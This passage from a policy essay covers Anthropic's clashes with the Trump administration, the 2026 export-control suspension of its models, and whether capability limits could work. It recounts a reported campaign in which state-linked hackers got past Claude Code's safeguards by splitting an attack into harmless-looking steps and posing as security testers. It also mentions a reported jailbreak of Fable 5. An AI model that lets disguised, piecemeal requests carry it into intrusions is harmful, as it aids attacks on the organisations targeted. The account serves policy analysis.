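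Trump's AI advisor accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in response to an essay by Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going. Lee (2025) noted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that frustration with the company had been building for months. Clark found the accusation "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

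Sacks had a point about incentives, since California's SB 53 was less of a burden for Anthropic than for competitors that had published less about their safety work. But the law exempts smaller companies, including the startups Sacks wanted to protect, and Anthropic says it helped shape that exemption. His claim about the "frenzy" is harder to defend, because few of that year's state AI bills were about frontier developers.

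A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, listing areas where the company and the administration agreed. He cited a $200 million Pentagon agreement, praise for the Action Plan and support for building more power plants. He also quoted Vance on maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its harms. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended the company.

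Amodei then used the China argument against his critics. He wrote that "the real risk to American AI leadership" was the sale of American chips to Chinese data centers, not one state law for the largest companies. The comparison is sensible because publishing a safety plan takes little time and advanced chips are what Chinese developers most lack. It also shows how far the argument had narrowed in a week, from Clark saying he was afraid of the technology to his company defending itself by explaining how best to beat China.

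The approach changed little that winter. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported in early December that Amodei had met administration officials and senators from both parties. Amodei agreed with Trump on the importance of "America and its democratic allies winning the AI race".

### The hacking campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that matched its warnings about adversaries. It said that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers divided the attack into steps that looked harmless and pretended to be doing legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work,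 although Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

Less than three weeks later, Chhabra addressed a Senate subcommittee as Anthropic's head of national security (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that would have let other experts check its account. If the account is right, the Chinese state was using AI for espionage, as Anthropic had said it would. But the hackers used an American model they were not allowed to use. A longer American lead in AI would not have stopped them, and might have given them a better tool. Better safeguards and monitoring on American models would have helped more, and the reasons for adopting them do not depend on which country is ahead.

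### The June 2026 withdrawal

Relations between Anthropic and the administration broke down early in 2026. The company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to design a system for developers to voluntarily submit models before release. This was close to what OpenAI had proposed in March 2025, but it left out the protection from state laws.

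Ten days later the government used a compulsory power instead. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos 5. On June 12, it received a letter from Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone.

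Anthropic and the administration disagree about the reason for the directive. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak the model. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could also find. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an administration official said the company had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a commentator who suspected that the administration was not very worried about the model and was continuing its feud with Anthropic.

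The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Earlier AI controls had covered chips and model weights, but the letter treated typing a question to a model on an American server as an export. The department had advised companies since 2009 that such remote access was not an export. Mayer Brown thought the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

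On June 26 the government let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

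The episode shows a weakness in treating misuse as something adversaries do. As written, the directive barred a Canadian nurse from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. Americans lost access only because Anthropic had no fast way to sort its customers by nationality. There was little reason to act unless the jailbreak was dangerous, in which case a rule about nationality was the wrong response.

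Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions like these could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The immediate delay of nineteen days was small, about a tenth of a six-month lead. Anthropic could continue most of its research in the meantime, although its foreign employees could not use the two models. The damage to trust could last longer. A foreign business that lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to consider a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can switch off. Microsoft had made the same argument about chips the year before.

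### Whether the framing worked

Defenders of Anthropic's approach say it preserved testing under a hostile administration. Testing did survive, and by mid-2026 the government was paying more attention to the dangers of new models than Vance's speech had suggested it would. Whether Anthropic's wording was responsible is less clear. MacKenzie attributed the institute's survival to support from both parties, the industry and the public, and the Frontier Model Forum had asked for similar tests without mentioning China. New models that could find serious software flaws probably did more to change officials' minds than any filing.

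Presenting safety as national security did not protect Anthropic either. Sacks attacked the company seven months after the filing, and eight months after that the government used national security powers against it.

One criticism is that talk of beating China feeds the race that makes AI dangerous. Anthropic probably contributed little to that race, because the administration had committed itself to American dominance before the company made its arguments. But when Amodei accepted that safety laws could let China get ahead, he conceded the main premise of the people who wanted to override those laws, and he later had to argue that SB 53 was too light to have that effect.

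The other complaint, that the framing hides the risk of accidents, has held up better. CAISI's list of tasks covered weapons, cyberattacks and foreign influence, and the benchmark in the June 2026 order measures hacking ability. Both address what a hostile person could do with a model, the question Anthropic and the other companies raised with officials in 2025.

The events of June 2026 also exposed a drawback that neither side had stressed. National security law gives officials broad power to act quickly and in secret, based on evidence that companies and the public may never see. Anthropic objected that the government should be able to block unsafe models only under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Those conditions are reasonable, but a company that asks the government to treat AI as a national security matter can't assume the government will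 meet them.

Others made similar criticisms from different political positions. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary program was really a system of compulsory approval. The Brennan Center (2026), a liberal legal institute, described the ban on foreign users as "chaotic". Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" made case by case without clear rules. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August but would not publish it. By 2026 American developers had something close to the licensing Altman had asked Congress for in 2023, but without the known standards he had asked for.

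### Loss of control and limits on capability

Loss of control is harder to fit into the China argument than misuse, because the most direct precaution is for developers to stop and check their systems before making them more capable. American developers could, for example, agree on a capability limit that no developer would exceed before showing that its safeguards were adequate.

They would need a way to measure capability. One candidate is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage of N tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

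(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity. But predicting text well is only part of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Reinforcement learning like that used for DeepSeek's R1 can greatly improve a model's reasoning without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could build a much more capable system while staying within the perplexity limit.

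Such an agreement would bind only the developers that joined. A Chinese company six months behind would reach the agreed limit about six months after American developers had stopped there. By the reasoning in OpenAI's 2025 filing, the agreement would therefore give China an advantage. It could still work if Chinese developers joined, if both governments enforced it, or if American developers could finish their safeguards before developers outside the agreement caught up.

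Checking compliance would be difficult too. Anyone can measure the perplexity of a Chinese model with published weights, but not that of a model a company keeps for its own use. Limiting chips would not be a complete substitute, because a developer could use better algorithms to pass the perplexity limit without buying more chips.

In May 2026, Lehane suggested that China might join a global system for governing AI, which could be one way to include Chinese developers. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but it believes they will go best when America is far ahead. A limit that only American developers followed would shrink that lead before the talks began.
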